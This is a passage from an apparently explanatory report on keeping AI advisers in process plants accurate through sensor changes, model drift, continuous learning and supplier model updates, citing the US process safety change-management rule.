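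| Replaced or recalibrated sensor | The link between the reading and the plant's real state | Input checks and fault-injection tests for that sensor |
| Revised procedure | Advice based on the old text | Questions about that procedure, and a search for leftover copies |
| New pipework or trip limit | What counts as the right answer | The hazard analysis, the simulator and the affected scenarios |
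| Use on another unit | Most of the case | The assurance case, reusing only what the owner can show still applies |

An AI adviser can become less accurate even if its code stays the same, because sensors drift, heat exchangers foul and operators adopt new habits. The owner needs to check it regularly, for example by comparing each month's recommendations with what the plant later turned out to have been doing, and to take it out of service if its errors exceed a set limit.

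Tools that learn as they run are even harder to assess. ControlRooms' chief executive says that every alert and operator interaction "makes the agents smarter". If the model itself changes, earlier tests do not show how it will behave afterwards. Adelard considers continuous learning acceptable only where the plant can tolerate anything the AI might later do. If the system only adds notes to a searchable store, the model stays fixed, but a wrong note can still produce wrong advice. Buyers should ask the seller which kind of learning the product uses.

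Language models that run on a supplier's computers raise a similar problem, because the supplier may replace the model on its own schedule. The plant's contract should require the supplier to keep the same version until the owner has had time to test a new one. The owner can do this by running the new version in the background for a few months and recording its advice without showing it to the crew.

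Older rules already partly cover updates to AI decision support. The US process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires owners of hazardous chemical processes to review changes to technology, equipment and procedures before making them, and to train the affected staff. The rule long predates language models, but a new version that gives operators different instructions is the kind of change it exists to control. Training matters as much as testing, because operators who have spent two years learning the old version's mistakes will still be watching for those when the new version arrives, instead of the ones it makes.
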